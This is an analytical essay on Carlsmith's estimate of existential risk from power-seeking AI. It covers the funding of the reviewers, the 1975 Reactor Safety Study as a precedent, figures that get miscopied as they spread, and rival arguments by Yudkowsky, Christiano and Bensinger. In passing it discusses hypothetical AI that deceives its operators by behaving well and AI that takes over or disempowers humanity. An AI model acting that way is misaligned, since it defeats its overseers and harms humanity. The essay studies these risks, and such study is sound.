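Premise 6, unlike the five forecasts before it, is mostly a judgment about whether the outcome would be bad. Carlsmith says the term "existential catastrophe" is meant to pick out events that people who care about the long-term future "should be extremely concerned to prevent". A reader who agrees with premise 6 therefore accepts a claim about what people ought to care about. Carlsmith gives this premise a probability of 95% and multiplies it with the probabilities of the forecasts.

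Part of the premise is a forecast of what AI systems would do with the world once they controlled it, and Carlsmith concentrates on that part. He argues against the hope that intelligent minds will converge on the right values by saying that a program built to lose at chess won't start to see, as it gets smarter, that it ought to win or reduce poverty. He also mentions that the AI systems might be conscious, and might have pleasant lives or get what they want, but he says he won't discuss this much, even though a reader's values make the most difference in those cases.

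Suppose two readers agree that AI systems in control of the world would have a 30% chance of building a flourishing civilisation of conscious AIs, and would otherwise build nothing of value. The first thinks such a civilisation would be as good as a human one, so she gives premise 6 a probability of 70%. The second thinks it would be a catastrophe for humans to lose the future in either case, so he gives it 100%. With Carlsmith's other credences, they arrive at 3.8% and 5.4%, although they agree about every future event. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that people could see his claims "falsified or confirmed", but nothing that happens by then could show which reader is right.

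This probably explains some of the split among the superforecasters, most of whom gave premise 6 either a very high or a very low probability. A good record at predicting elections doesn't qualify someone to answer a question about values, so nobody should defer to the panel's 40% on this premise, and the same goes for Carlsmith's 95%.

Garfinkel had this problem with the previous premise. He wasn't sure which outcomes count as the permanent disempowerment of humanity, the main thing Carlsmith is trying to predict. His test case was *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a world dominated by "ems", computer emulations of human brains. Carlsmith replied that it depends on whether ems are human, as he was inclined to think, and on how deliberately people had handed over power. He would call it an edge case if ems took over through voluntary trade but most humans wouldn't have wanted this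 on reflection.

He also told Garfinkel that humans could be disempowered without anyone persecuting them, if they were "simply deprived of resources or opportunities", especially on a cosmic scale. On that reading, people might live comfortably on Earth while AI systems control everything else. Readers who picture this and readers who picture mass killing could reasonably assign very different probabilities to premise 6, and might not realise they were judging different futures.

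Carlsmith could have avoided much of this by stopping at premise 5. His first five credences give a 5.4% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070, and he says in a footnote that this overall probability seems less ambiguous than the separate premises. Leaving the ethical judgment out of the calculation would hardly have changed the figure, and readers could have decided for themselves how bad disempowerment would be.

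### The foundation's money

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, had been funding work on AI risk for years when his report became public in April 2021. One recipient was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes a three-year grant of $3.75 million, after $500,000 in 2016. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $7.7 million over two years. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* reports about $4.6 million for the 2019 and 2020 classes of its fellowship for AI researchers. Karnofsky also lists 2020 grants to two AI research centres and for work on making AI systems harder to fool. Metaculus' *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021) puts Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants for all of 2021 at $64.1 million, including some made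 after the report.

A finding of negligible risk would have embarrassed a foundation that was spending this much, though it might also have saved the foundation a great deal of money, which was part of the reason for investigating. The grants give the foundation a motive to prefer a high risk estimate, but they aren't evidence that it received one.

At least three of the ten named reviewers worked at organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Soares worked at MIRI, which said when it announced the 2020 grant that Open Philanthropy's money would cover roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021 (MIRI, 2020). Thorstad and Tarsney were at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which Karnofsky names among the major grantees of 2020. Other reviewers may have had ties that these grant pages don't list.

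The three disagree with one another, however. Soares gave the highest estimate of all twelve reviewers, Thorstad gave the lowest, and Tarsney's was close to Carlsmith's. Soares's estimate is weaker evidence of independence from the foundation than Thorstad's, because a higher estimate only strengthens the case for spending on AI risk. If Thorstad was right that the risk is about one in five million, much of the foundation's AI programme would be hard to justify, yet the foundation published his review. It had also funded MIRI in 2016 "despite strong reservations about their research agenda", so taking its money didn't require agreeing with it.

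Some reviewers already knew the work. Carlsmith thanks 22 people for their input on earlier stages, among them Soares, Garfinkel, Yudkowsky and several of his own colleagues. On the review form, he offered to answer questions by email or phone while reviewers read. This probably cleared up misunderstandings, but it also gave him a chance to persuade reviewers before they gave their probabilities. However, reviewers could also send the foundation comments that Carlsmith wouldn't see.

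Two reviewers with very different estimates thought Carlsmith had been fair. Garfinkel, whose estimate was less than a tenth of Carlsmith's, wrote that the report treated both sides fairly and didn't make its case "in a lawyer-like way". Soares, whose estimate was higher than Carlsmith's, called it "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Both had helped with earlier drafts, so they aren't ideal witnesses. But people usually notice when a writer treats their own side unfairly, and these two disagreed with Carlsmith in opposite directions.

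The reviewers praised how Carlsmith handled the argument, but a funder could easily have influenced the result earlier, by choosing whom to ask. Someone who finds the subject silly is unlikely to read a long report and answer twenty questions about it. To show that the choice of reviewers distorted the result, a critic would need a list of everyone the foundation approached, including those who refused, or a second panel picked by someone else.

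Good Judgment's panel comes fairly close to the second. The foundation paid for it, but the forecasters came from Good Judgment's own pool, and their overall estimate was a fifth of Carlsmith's. The foundation announced the results, and Open Philanthropy published a page about the contract, which it says it doesn't usually do for such agreements. It would be strange for a funder that wanted to inflate the risk to pay for and publicise such a low estimate. Publishing low estimates is strong evidence that the foundation didn't hide unwelcome answers, though its money may still have influenced Carlsmith's own thinking.

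### The opposite charge

Yudkowsky thinks the pressure went the other way. In 2025 Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued online that people who seek modest changes at AI companies tend to reason better than people who campaign for radical ones, because they have to convince a well-informed audience. Yudkowsky replied by asking how the moderates at Open Philanthropy had come to believe things that now looked crazy even to others. He cited Cotra's median of 2050 and Carlsmith's 5%, which he said "involved only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI".

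His explanation was that moderates "are selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things". A forecast of AGI in 2050 with a 5% risk let people sound reasonable to each other and feel comfortable at the same social gatherings, whether or not it was true.

Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, answered that the description of the 80% was "false as stated". The premise is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, which is a stronger claim than saying somebody will try. An APS system is also much more than an agent, because it must have advanced capability and strategic awareness. Shlegeris pointed out that Cotra's report was from 2020, not 2021. Yudkowsky accepted both corrections and said he had been posting from his phone.

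Greenblatt could settle the matter quickly because he could quote the premise and the definition. He still agreed that the report suffers from the multiple-stage fallacy, called it "importantly wrong", and said he had thought so when it came out. In his view, AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems.

Carlsmith's 80% credence in the incentives premise couldn't have lowered his total much. If he had been certain of that premise and kept his other credences, the total would have been 6.4%. Anyone who thinks 5% was far too low has to attribute most of the error to other premises, or to the omission of catastrophes that don't satisfy all six.

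Greenblatt said he would give the incentives premise about 90%, and another commenter immediately offered to bet against him. The commenter thought spending of more than $1 billion a year on the goal would count as a strong incentive, and that people were obviously already trying. Greenblatt had a much larger sum in mind and was thinking of when APS systems become feasible, by which time some other design might look more competitive. He also thought it very likely that people would pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system right away. The two seem to have agreed on most of the facts and differed over the wording. One participant spent two minutes searching the report for what counts as "strong" and found little.

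The corrections didn't refute Yudkowsky's main charge, since people can drift towards respectable numbers whatever the content of premise 2. Another commenter agreed with him, arguing that a powerful funder doesn't have to punish anyone for people to conform, just as people will compliment a dictator's clothes without being asked. Others who had been around in 2022 remembered no such pressure on beliefs about when AI would arrive. Someone else noted that the people Yudkowsky was deriding had given his own institute millions of dollars when it had less money.

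To prove the charge, someone would have to show that Carlsmith's circle rewarded low numbers and that this lowered his credences. The public evidence is thin and mixed. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to are unusually worried about AI, which should have raised his estimate. Yudkowsky says that an overlapping group pushed estimates down. Both pressures may have existed, and a reader can't tell from the 5% which was stronger.

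The timing of Carlsmith's revision counts somewhat against Yudkowsky, who says these figures "sounded very moderate to moderates before the ChatGPT Moment". In May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Carlsmith announced that he had gone above 10%, so he didn't wait for public opinion to make a higher number respectable. The two anonymous reviewers, who had the least reason to care how they sounded, gave 2% and less than 0.001%. Anonymity didn't bring out hidden pessimism in them, but two people can't show much, and neither was necessarily part of the group Yudkowsky had in mind. An anonymous survey of the foundation's staff in 2021 would be far better evidence.

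### Was the mistake obvious at the time?

The commenters also argued about what anyone can fairly conclude in hindsight. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, read Yudkowsky as saying that Cotra and Carlsmith had been wrong in a way that seems obvious once you think about it, and that such a mistake is evidence of a fault in how they were thinking.

One critic replied that calling something obvious afterwards adds nothing. He had thought about many of these questions before 2020 and found them hard. If someone made a clear prediction and it came true, he was willing to trust that person's worldview more. But people say "it was obvious all along" both when it was and when they merely guessed right, and he worried that onlookers would come to remember it as obvious too.

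Wentworth answered with an example from mathematics. Somebody publishes a proof, and everyone accepts it. Years later someone else finds a counterexample, so mathematicians reread the proof and discover the bad step. They already had the evidence they needed to find it, and the useful question is why nobody noticed.

A third commenter suggested a rule that seems fair to both. Someone who called a claim obviously false beforehand should gain more credit than someone who merely doubted it if the claim turns out false, and lose more if it turns out true. The rule requires a dated record, which exists for Cotra's forecast because Yudkowsky published his attack on it in 2021 and said there that his own median seemed to fall well before 2050. Even so, their disagreement was smaller than his tone suggests. Another commenter supposed that he meant 2040. Cotra's model already gave AI a probability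 of about 25% by that year, and the commenter thought the difference between that and Yudkowsky's 50% was tiny for this field.

Shorter timelines are something like a counterexample to Cotra's median, but no event has refuted Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and even a catastrophe wouldn't strictly refute it. Anyone who says the estimate was obviously foolish has to find the bad step by rereading the argument, as Soares tried to do in 2021 when he objected to the way Carlsmith had split it up.

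## What happens when the number leaves the report

Readers can find the bad step in an argument only if they have the argument in front of them. Most people come across a risk estimate in a summary, a talk or someone else's article, which may leave out much of the reasoning. American nuclear regulators had this problem in the 1970s with a study that multiplied probabilities much as Carlsmith does.

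### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s nobody could work out the risk of a meltdown from the accident record, because no reactor of the standard commercial type had melted down. The US Atomic Energy Commission therefore paid for a theoretical estimate. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one official had wondered beforehand whether they dared attempt such a study "till we really know how". About 60 people, led by the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, spent three years and $4 million on it. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result in October 1975, and it is often called WASH-1400, after its document number.

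Rasmussen's team used event trees, which start with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branch at each safety system according to whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along one path gives the probability of that accident. To estimate how often a safety system fails, the team used fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the broken parts or human errors that could have caused it. Carlsmith's six premises are like a single path through an event tree.

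The NRC later asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They thought it made no sense to call event trees fundamentally flawed, since the trees only apply logic. One member, Frank von Hippel, added that he doubted anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could prove.

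They were much harsher about the numbers. An accident that requires three failures, each with a probability of one in a hundred, has a probability of one in a million if the failures are independent, but a fire or an earthquake can cause all three at once. A fire had damaged the reactor's cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where the builders had broken rules meant to stop one fire from disabling several safety systems by keeping cables apart.

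The study's estimate for three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, shows how much this can matter. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred takes the other rods with it, the probability is 10⁻⁶. Rasmussen's team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean:

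√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The ordinary average of the same two figures is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times as high. Decades later, Bates's estimate of AI risk also depended heavily on the choice between a geometric and an ordinary average.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low overall. Rasmussen's team had mostly ignored operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which raised the estimates, but had probably underestimated failures with a common cause, which lowered them. The reviewers were certain only that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five in either direction, was too small. But the electric power industry's research institute argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's results were most likely too pessimistic, and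 too optimistic by a factor of four at most.

### The summary and the retraction

Few people read the full study, which was nearly a foot thick. The reviewers called it "inscrutable" because they found its calculations so hard to follow, and said this had made proper peer review very difficult. Most of the policymakers and members of the public who read any of it read the separate Executive Summary.

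A table in that summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) lists a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident as 1 in 5 billion, in the same column as 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles and 1 in 2 million for lightning. The car and lightning figures come from counting deaths. The reactor figure comes from the model and is far less certain, but the table has no warning about this. The factor of five appears only in notes under the graphs. The summary also says that other kinds of accident are about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. A footnote explains that this counts only deaths soon after the accident, so it leaves out later cancers.

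Lewis and colleagues concluded that the summary described the study poorly. They said it was written in a "generally soothing tone" for the public, not for busy decision-makers.

NRC (1979) accepted the review's findings on 18 January 1979. It withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. But it supported wider use of the method. Its staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare reactor designs if they took the criticisms into account, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. They also had to send the review to everyone known to have received the study and attach it to any further copies of the study or its summary that they handed out, which nobody can do for a figure that people have already copied into slides and blog posts.

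The NRC had rejected the study's overall number as well as the way the summary presented it. When a television interviewer in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* suggested, roughly, that the study was fine and only the summary was bad, Lewis answered that this wasn't quite right. The part of the study that held up best was the list of ways an accident could happen. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, minor disturbances and human error contributed a lot to the risk, and the reviewers complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Studying the list would have prepared someone better for that accident than relying on the 1 in 5 billion figure.

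The reviewers' advice applies fairly directly to AI. Where data are poor, they recommended using the trees to map possible accidents, admitting the limits of knowledge, and giving bounds instead of a single number. They accepted subjective probabilities for individual steps when these came from people with relevant experience, and pointed out that the betting odds on racehorses are remarkably accurate. They were more cautious about events nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. Nobody has experienced AI disempowering humanity either. Under this advice, Carlsmith would keep his premises but replace the headline figure of 5% with the full range from his sensitivity tests, which reaches about 40%.

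Unlike the NRC's summary, Carlsmith's report doesn't hide the uncertainty. It gives that range, along with many doubts about his numbers. People who don't read the report will learn about the uncertainty only if he or others mention it elsewhere.

### The Harvard talk

Carlsmith's *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* records a talk he gave to Harvard Effective Altruism, a student group, in March 2022. He included all six premises and their credences, explained that each one assumes the premises before it, and told the audience to take the numbers "with a grain of salt". He also warned that having many premises might lower the final probability, and encouraged the audience to try their own numbers.

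In the talk, Carlsmith said that he had become more worried since 2021, "especially for premises two through five", and that his overall estimate was now somewhere above 10%. The note he added to the report two months later doesn't say which premises had changed. He said he hadn't pinned down his new figures, but as an illustration, raising each of those four probabilities by about 18% of its value would bring the product to 10%. Alignment difficulty, for example, would go from 40% to 47%.

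He also barely argued for the first premise, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, because other speakers in the series were covering timelines. He skipped the last one, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, because he thought people rarely disagree about it. The superforecasters who reviewed his report later that year were sharply divided over that premise. He introduced instrumental convergence, the claim that Garfinkel and Thorstad criticised most, remarked that there were questions to ask about it, and moved on.

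He gave the range only when someone asked how confident he was. He said his estimate could reach 40% or higher in some moods and be quite low in others, and that reviewers' estimates ran from very low to 70% or 80%. Anyone who left before the questions would have heard 5% and "above 10%", but not how much his or his reviewers' estimates varied. In response to another question, he said he had arrived at his numbers by surveying himself repeatedly over several weeks and looking at the medians and the spread.

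He ended the talk by calling AI risk "the most serious issue that we as a species face right now" and inviting the students to get involved. He doesn't defend that claim in the report. Even a student who accepted all six credences on his slides couldn't conclude from them that AI is the most serious issue, because a ranking also requires estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and any other candidates.

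A short talk can't contain everything in a long report, and Carlsmith repeatedly referred his audience to the report, but the transcript has become teaching material in its own right. One commenter pointed out that, in a passage on why power is useful, the transcript had "loss of objectives" where Carlsmith had meant "lots of objectives", and said this was worth fixing because several AI alignment courses were using the text. The transcript now has the correct wording.

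Another commenter objected to the work by Alexander Turner that Carlsmith had cited in support of instrumental convergence. The commenter argued that Turner's theorems generally don't apply to environments with an element of chance, or to situations where the agent can undo its action, and that very few readers understand these limits because following the theorems takes about 20 formal definitions. Carlsmith had described the result in a few sentences, saying that many objectives give a system a strong reason to keep its options open. If the commenter is right, the result reached the Harvard audience without some of its conditions.

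### A blog series and a careers guide

Karnofsky had spoken about timelines in the same lecture series a week earlier. His 2021 blog series, "The Most Important Century", had already brought several of the foundation's reports to a wider audience. In it he kept the spread of dates, giving transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. He also described several forecasting methods, including Cotra's biological anchors. But readers of the blog series can't change the weights on the anchors and see how the date changes, as readers of Cotra's report can.

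These are also probabilities that AI will arrive, not that it will cause a catastrophe. When someone at Harvard asked for a general-audience introduction, Carlsmith's suggestions included the series' article on why alignment might be hard with deep learning. He added that it "doesn't go through the full argument". It mostly bears on his third premise, so a reader who found it completely convincing would still need to decide whether people would deploy misaligned systems and whether the damage could be contained.

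Karnofsky was more restrained than Carlsmith about what readers should do. He ended the series with a "call to vigilance" instead of the usual call to action because he thought it was often unclear which actions would help.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published a profile of AI risk in August 2022, and the version on the Effective Altruism Forum links to Carlsmith's talk. The profile keeps the three properties that define APS systems. It also separates the question of why anyone would deploy a dangerous system from the question of whether alignment is hard, and it answers a long list of objections. But its purpose is to help people choose a career, so it also has to claim that people can do something about the problem and that too few are trying. Carlsmith left out both claims, and the reviewers of his report never assessed them because Open Philanthropy didn't ask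 about them.

### Copied figures

Short written summaries can preserve the structure surprisingly well. In one, written for a course on machine learning safety, a student went through all six premises and gave a personal credence for each: 75%, 90%, 55%, 85%, 50% and 90%. These multiply to about 14%. The student disagreed with Carlsmith on every premise and could say by how much. But the student ends by telling readers that the point is a "non-trivial and possibly significant risk", not the specific numbers, even though Carlsmith gave numbers to avoid phrases like this.

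Readers can also misread a number when it is listed beside estimates of something else. One table of results from the 2022 forecasting tournament lists Carlsmith at about 14% by 2070, next to forecasts of the probability that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity, but he never estimated that probability. The figure is close to the product of his first four credences, 13.5%, which is his probability that misaligned AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage. Covid-19 did far more damage than that in the United States alone and killed far less than a tenth of the population.

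Some changes look more like copying mistakes. One online summary of the superforecasters' review gives their probability for the alignment premise as 25%, while Carlsmith reports 58%. His post, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, links to a public spreadsheet of individual forecasts. The median for alignment was 50% when the forecasters worked alone and 58% after they had discussed the premises, so a different round of forecasting doesn't explain the 25%. Their final median for the next premise, that misaligned systems will do great damage, was 25%, so whoever wrote the summary probably copied the figure from the wrong row.

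The mistake hardly affects the overall risk estimate, since the final medians multiply to a tiny number either way. But it reverses the panel's most interesting result, that its members were more worried than Carlsmith about alignment. With 25% in place of 58%, the panel seems less worried than he was, and someone hoping to change its members' minds would waste time arguing about the wrong premise. A reader can catch this mistake because the forecasters gave a separate probability for each premise. If they had published only an overall estimate, nobody could have mixed up the premises, but readers also wouldn't have learned that the panel was more worried than Carlsmith about alignment.

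### From "not negligible" to "act"

Vague phrases such as "non-trivial risk" matter more when people use them to make decisions. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, criticises what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. Someone makes a dramatic claim about the future, and a critic replies that it's implausible and poorly supported. Instead of offering more evidence, the defender says that even a 1% chance of the claim being true would make the stakes enormous, and that this is enough to justify acting on it.

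Thorstad's main target here is the "time of perils" hypothesis rather than anything in Carlsmith's report. On this hypothesis, the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there for perhaps a million years. Without a fall like this, humanity probably won't last long enough to produce the vast future populations that make preventing extinction today look so valuable.

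He objects first that anyone can invent claims with enormous stakes. In his example, everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless dramatic stories about the far future and most of them exclude each other, so most must have tiny probabilities. Anyone who gives one of them 1% has to explain why it is so much more likely than the others.

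He also points out that each repetition of the move lowers the expected value further. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a 0.01% chance to a future with 10⁵² happy people, and calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10²⁸ lives. If the calculation depends on a dozen further claims, each with a 1% chance of being true given the ones before, the probability that all of them are true is 10⁻²⁴, which reduces the 10²⁸ lives to 10,000.

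The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes, replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He had been pointing out a mistake in an earlier paper, not trying to prove that the time of perils has a 1% chance of being real. In that paper, Thorstad called the case for the hypothesis "inconclusive" as if that were enough to set it aside. Yetter-Chappell argued that an inconclusive case can still leave a 10% chance that the hypothesis is true, which should affect what people do when the hypothesis is so important. He also thought the time of perils was far more credible than endless carols.

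Yetter-Chappell seems right about the logic, and Thorstad seems right about what has to come next. Another commenter suggested that their real disagreement was over whether the probability is very low, say below 1 in 10,000. Neither can settle that by explaining expected value. They need arguments for a number, and a decomposed report like Carlsmith's is at least an attempt to supply them. The 5% rests on six stated premises, with reasons for and against each, so citing it isn't an example of the gambit unless someone treats it as proof that the risk is "non-negligible" and then dismisses every criticism of the premises because the argument needs nothing more.

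The best defence of acting on a small probability is a comparison with everyday risks, which doesn't depend on 10⁵² people. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Thorstad also quotes, observe that driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt. Carlsmith's 5% is tens of thousands of times higher. If that estimate is sound, serious precautions are plainly reasonable, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

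How much precaution is reasonable depends on what it achieves. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Suppose that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive. The spending then saves

8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 80,000

lives on average, at $12,500 each. American regulators routinely approve safety rules that cost millions of dollars for each life they save, so this would be an excellent bargain for a government. But it's more than the several thousand dollars that GiveWell estimates its best charities need to save a life. On this lower bound, and counting only people alive today, AI risk deserves a lot of public money without being the best use of a donation. Someone who wants to call it the most serious issue in the world needs a better estimate of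 what the money can do, or an argument about future generations, which brings back the claims that Thorstad disputes.

Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 1 in 100,000 also can't be right unless the risk is at least that large. If the risk is 5%, the billion dollars has to remove only one five-thousandth of it. If the risk is 0.1%, the money has to remove a hundredth, which is harder but not absurd. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Thorstad put the risk at about one in five million. Even removing all of that risk would achieve only a fiftieth of the reduction Greaves and MacAskill's figure requires. "Not negligible" could describe either 5% or 0.1%, although the billion dollars would have to remove fifty times as large a share of the smaller risk.

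## How persuasive essays were scrutinised by comparison

Yudkowsky, the best-known essayist on AI risk, uses more specific language than "not negligible". In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he says he would gladly take a powerful AI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because humanity isn't on course to do even that well. But he gives no probabilities for the steps in his argument, so his critics couldn't substitute their own, as Carlsmith's reviewers could with his six credences. Yudkowsky's critics still often identified where they disagreed with him.

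### Christiano's 27 disagreements

Yudkowsky numbered more than forty points in "AGI Ruin" but admitted he had organised them poorly. One reader wrote a *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* to put them in a clearer order. MIRI later published a revised version that starts with ideas the original took for granted, such as the claim that a highly intelligent AI could pursue almost any goal.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agrees that AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that no existing alignment plan is very likely to work without a lot of changes. Christiano was more optimistic than Yudkowsky, and a reader who knew only that might have assumed he rejected these claims.

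Some of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky are as precise as anything on Carlsmith's review forms. For example, he agrees that alignment has to work the first time anyone runs a system capable of killing everyone, but rejects the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky conflates the two claims.

Readers can check this charge against the list. Yudkowsky grants in his third point that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but he says in his thirteenth that many of the problems won't show up in those systems. His example is an AI that behaves well only to deceive its operators. He reasons that if this problem is typical, about half of the others will first appear after it does. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance, and that if they solve it, they can study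 the problems that follow.

The numbering was of limited help, as only four of Christiano's 27 disagreements cite a numbered point. In many of the others, he describes what Yudkowsky "often" says or "seems" to think, and at least once he misdescribed Yudkowsky's view. He wrote that Yudkowsky was fairly confident that nobody could train a powerful system by imitating human thoughts. A commenter read Yudkowsky's point as a claim about safety, and Yudkowsky confirmed this reading. He thought such training could certainly produce a powerful system, but that the system would eventually imitate people only as a means to its own goals. For him, the important question was whether this would happen before or after the system surpassed humans. Christiano replied that 50% seemed a more reasonable starting point and asked for an argument.

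The lack of probabilities in Yudkowsky's list matters most for Christiano's most common complaint, made in five of the disagreements, that Yudkowsky is overconfident. That is an objection to how high a probability is, and the list doesn't give any. If Yudkowsky gives some claim 99% and Christiano gives it 50%, they disagree a lot. If the figures are 70% and 50%, they hardly disagree, and readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. When a commenter suggested that they and Christiano differed mainly on timing, Christiano had to supply figures himself, guessing a 15% chance of a singularity, or runaway technological change, by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

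Readers did get errors corrected. Christiano had written that AI would make human work on alignment obsolete well before it needed a superhuman understanding of much of the world. A commenter who went through his items one by one doubted this, and Christiano agreed he was wrong and marked the words as retracted.

Another commenter objected to Yudkowsky's nineteenth point, that nobody knows how to make an AI care about particular things in the world and not just about its inputs. The commenter argued that human genes reliably produce people who care about dogs, food and their families. After a few replies, the commenter and a critic had narrowed the dispute without stating any probabilities. They agreed that the example shows that a process can reliably produce particular values, but not that anyone can choose which ones.

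### Chalmers asks for premises

In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether there was a canonical source for the argument, preferably with premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, responded with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. His argument concerns AI that can reason about the hard sciences about as well as people can, and it goes roughly like this:

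1. Without breakthroughs in alignment, such an AI will want to kill everyone if it can, provided that it understands its situation and doesn't value human survival.
2. Without those breakthroughs, it won't value human survival.
3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will soon make such systems capable enough to understand their situation and kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time, and the first three premises hold, early systems of this kind will very likely kill everyone.
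5. Breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

When Bensinger looked for sources to cite, he found gaps in the written case. His defence of premise 1 needs an account of why MIRI expects such systems to pursue goals, and he knew of no good one. MIRI had never written a canonical argument for premise 3, and he didn't think it had a centralised one for premise 5. It also hadn't published a detailed discussion of "pivotal acts", uses of AI that would stop anyone else from destroying the world with it, although several of his supporting claims are about them. Yudkowsky had been making the case for well over a decade, but his colleague Bensinger wrote down these gaps only after someone asked for premises.

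The list also shows where the argument is loose. Bensinger calls the first three premises "strong defaults" and gives no percentages. Suppose that "strong default" and "very likely" both mean 90%, with each figure assuming the premises before it. The probability that premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 all hold is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66,

which few people would call very likely. Bensinger expects this objection. He says he could switch to a probabilistic argument, or stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make premise 4 true. The stipulation saves premise 4 only by making the first three harder to establish.

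Premise 5 is stronger than it needs to be. As Bensinger says, breakthroughs might happen and still not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. A critic could therefore refute the premise as stated by pointing to one real breakthrough, while barely weakening the conclusion.

Commenters objected to particular premises. One thought premise 1 was overstated, because an AI merely indifferent to people would still need them until it could replace everything they do to keep it running. The same commenter objected that premise 3 combines two very different abilities, understanding one's situation and killing everyone. Another argued that intelligence alone won't give an AI a decisive lead in technology, since new technology also requires experiments.

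A third commenter couldn't tell how capable the AI was supposed to be. Bensinger suggested comparing it with perhaps the top 5% of Americans with science PhDs, and said he would add some of his answers to the post. Weak critics can attack numbered premises just as easily. One commenter claimed to have done the task described as very difficult in premise 2 by training a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 549 stories about a shutdown phrase.

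Bensinger called the argument "artificially structured" because he doesn't think anyone expects ruin because of a neat deduction. People combine many observations and rules of thumb, and different ones matter most to different people. He also changed some of the content to suit the audience he imagined Chalmers had in mind. In an earlier essay, he had mostly avoided talking about an AI's goals and had argued instead that any sequence of actions that could achieve a sufficiently difficult result tends to be dangerous. In the version with premises, he wrote about what the AI wants, so a critic who refutes that version may not have refuted the one he prefers.

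A list of premises can also be too short to be much use. The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Christiano and Thorstad could both reject the second premise, but for very different reasons.

### The book that reviewers had to rebuild

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for general readers and stated their conclusion in the title. Several reviewers had to work out the argument's premises themselves.

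One reviewer, writing in The Argument (*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*), agreed with about half of the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The reviewer counted three premises that they defend at length: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The reviewer added two that they barely defend: that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. The reviewer accepted the first premise, was no surer about the second after reading the book, and found it exasperating to have to "reconstruct half its argument".

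Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks the case depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman one. The first two questions are close to Carlsmith's premises about alignment and disempowerment, on which his reviewers' probabilities varied most. Carlsmith gave his readers a list of premises to start from, whereas a careful reader of the book can work out a similar list from the text.

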